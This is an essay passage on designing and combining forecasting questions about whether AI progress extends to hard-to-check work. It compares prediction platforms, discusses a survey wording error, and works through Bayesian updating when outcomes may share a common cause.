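Under a *proper scoring rule*, people expect the best score when they report what they believe. The simplest such rule sets the penalty at the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. If you believe an event has a 70% chance and report 70%, your expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If you exaggerate and report 90%, it rises to 0.25. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski et al., 2021) notes that forecasters who are paid by such a rule do best by telling the truth, but that such payments are rare outside laboratories. Contests with one big prize are more common and can encourage exaggeration, because a cautious forecaster seldom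 finishes first among hundreds.

| Platform | Who settles the answer | What forecasters gain | Suitability for a slow question with expert judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | The site, under criteria written in advance | Scores and medals | Good, once the panel has its funding |
| Manifold | Usually whoever opened the market | Play money | Good for trying out the wording, weak for the final answer |
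| Real-money markets, such as Kalshi and Polymarket | The exchange, under the terms of the contract | Money | Poor |
| The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel | Published data, or a later vote of the panel | A record of accuracy | Good for collecting each side's probabilities |

Metaculus aims to write questions so that everyone understands which outcomes count, both before and after the event. It also groups long-running questions under longer-duration medals, so two-year forecasts don't have to compete for attention with short-term ones. A question that depends on a panel that has not yet been funded would suit Metaculus poorly because it would probably be annulled.

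*Long list of AI questions* describes Manifold's looser attitude as "anything goes" and suggests giving subjective questions to a "resolution council", a small group that agrees to judge them. The three-person panel in the specimen question is a version of this. Without such a group, the resolution depends heavily on the market's creator. In one Manifold market on whether AI would out-forecast Metaculus, the fallback was the creator's opinion of whether AI could do this. He promised not to trade in the market, which helps, but forecasters still had to predict his opinion as well as AI's ability.

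Real-money markets attract serious traders, but they price unlikely events badly when those events are years away. Suppose a trader could earn 4% a year elsewhere, so $1 in two years is worth about 92 cents today. If an event has a 3% chance, a bet against it has a 97% chance of paying $1 and is worth about 90 cents now. Nobody has a financial reason to bet against the event unless its price is above 10 cents. The market could therefore show 10% for something that every trader considers a 3% chance, unless the exchange pays interest on the money it holds. For a question like the Marcus–Brundage bet, that error could be as big as the forecast. Traders can also profit from loopholes in the wording. Prediction sites also offer only a small selection of general-interest questions, as Alexander (2026) complains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

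The Forecasting Research Institute's panel includes AI experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and can reach people who would never open a trading account. The institute could ask panelists what they would expect if the widening view were true, and what they would expect if the stall view were true. The main risk is that the wording of the questions could confuse them.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, describes a case. The institute wanted to know whether AI progress to 2030 would be slow, moderate or rapid. To get an answer it could score, it asked what percentage of the panel would choose each description in 2030. Its report then presented the average answer, 23% for "rapid", as the probability of rapid progress.

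The chance that progress is rapid and the chance that a panel will call it rapid can be very different numbers. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common choice if progress really is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. She should then put the chance of that verdict at 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. The percentage of panelists who choose "rapid" is a third number. At least one superforecaster admitted that he had misread the question. The institute corrected the report but defended the format, arguing that nobody can objectively score a direct question about how fast progress was. titotal proposes asking for the direct opinion as well as the prediction about the panel. For the specimen question, forecasters could likewise state both how likely AI's writing is to improve that much and how likely the editors are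 to notice.

The matched-control experiment might suit a smaller specialist site better. The Social Science Prediction Platform offers graduate students, faculty and other researchers $200 for their first six months if they forecast at least 80% of the projects posted (*About the Forecasting Panel*). The payment rewards participation rather than accuracy, but it gets people to answer technical questions that would bore a general audience.

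AI forecasters are a new option. Alexander reports that specialized systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, with ordinary chatbots about six months behind. AI could forecast every question here at very little cost. But the questions need conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a yes if the stall view is right, and Alexander lists conditional forecasting among AI's unproven abilities. For now, AI forecasts would be a good supplement to the two sides' own numbers.

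### Questions already open

Forecasters have already answered several questions that touch on the dispute:

| Question | Asked by | Forecast | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% METR horizon by the end of 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 hours | April–May 2026 |
| When that horizon reaches 8 hours | Forecasting Research Institute | Experts 2030, superforecasters 2028 | April–May 2026 |
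| Most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists | Forecasting Research Institute | 80%; if so, experts' median year is 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| Share of the panel that will call progress to 2030 "rapid" | titotal, on the institute's panel | 23% | 2025 |
| When AI scores 1.5 on RE-Bench | Metaculus | 16 November 2027 | June 2026 |
| AI resolves questions on Metaculus by 2030 | Metaculus | 70% | June 2026 |
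| Best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by the end of 2026 | Manifold | Median just under 40% | May 2026 |
| Best GSOBench score by the end of 2026 | Manifold | Median about 66% | March 2026 |

Most of these questions concern coding or AI research that is easy to check, so they can help with the coding yardstick but can't show which of the two views is right. The AGI question also covers hard-to-check work such as editing, because the institute's definition requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. But a "no" in 2028 wouldn't favor either view, since hardly anyone expects a "yes" by then.

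The Metaculus question about AI resolving questions is relevant because applying written rules to messy evidence takes judgment, as the birthday party showed. Metaculus forecasters expect AI to be trusted with this work by 2030.

Apart from the Marcus–Brundage bet, the closest existing question about writing is an item in Manifold's *AI singularity props* on whether the top score on EQ-Bench, a creative-writing leaderboard, will pass 2,000 before 2027. A language model judges the stories on that leaderboard, and another AI manages the market and resolves its questions. A score above 2,000 would show only that one model gives high ratings to another model's stories. No question in the table depends on what blinded editors, doctors or researchers prefer.

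### Combining the answers

Suppose that by early 2029 three questions have resolved yes, one each on writing, medicine and research. For simplicity, assume each had a 0.70 probability of resolving yes under the widening view and 0.25 under the stall view, so each yes has a Bayes factor of 2.8. If the answers are independent under each view, the combined Bayes factor is 2.8 × 2.8 × 2.8, or about 22, which raises the probability of the widening view from 50% to 96%.

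But all three answers could reflect a single cause. A company might release a model with far better pretraining, and editors, doctors and researchers might all prefer its work for that reason. The second and third answers would then add no evidence to the first, so the combined Bayes factor would still be 2.8 and the probability of the widening view would be only 74%.

The truth probably lies between these extremes, and a simple model gives an idea of where. Let there be some chance that one common cause decides all three answers together, and otherwise let them be independent. With a 50% chance of a common cause, the probability of three yeses is

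- 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.70³ = 0.52 under the widening view;
- 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.25³ = 0.13 under the stall view.

The Bayes factor is 3.9, so the widening view reaches 80%.

| Chance that one cause decides all three answers | Combined Bayes factor | Belief in widening after three yeses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 22 | 96% |
| 10% | 9.7 | 91% |
| 20% | 6.6 | 87% |
| 50% | 3.9 | 80% |
| 100% | 2.8 | 74% |

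Even a 10% chance of a common cause cuts the combined Bayes factor by more than half. Under the stall view, the probability that all three questions would independently resolve yes is less than 2%, so a common cause can be the most likely explanation for three yeses even if it was fairly improbable beforehand.

Forecasters can account for this without modeling the causes. Before the questions open, they can estimate, under each view, the probability that medicine resolves yes if writing has. In an invented example, they give 0.85 under the widening view and 0.60 under the stall view, so the second yes has a Bayes factor of only 1.4. If their probabilities for research after the first two yeses are 0.90 and 0.75, the third yes has a factor of 1.2. Multiplying the 2.8 from the first yes by 1.4 and 1.2 gives odds of about 4.8 to 1 for the widening view, or a probability of 83%.

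A different kind of evidence adds more than another question of the same kind. One example is whether the gain over a matched control grows with more training. Better pretraining can't explain a yes, which has a Bayes factor of about 3.7. If this question is independent of the other three, a yes would raise the probability of the widening view from 83% to about 95%.

The calculation has to include "no" answers too. One yes and two noes, if independent, give 2.8 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 0.45, which lowers the probability of the widening view to 31%. An annulled question normally has a Bayes factor of 1 and drops out, unless someone annulled it because of its likely answer. For example, if an AI company withdrew its funding from a panel just after a disappointing trial round, the missing result would be some evidence for the stall view.
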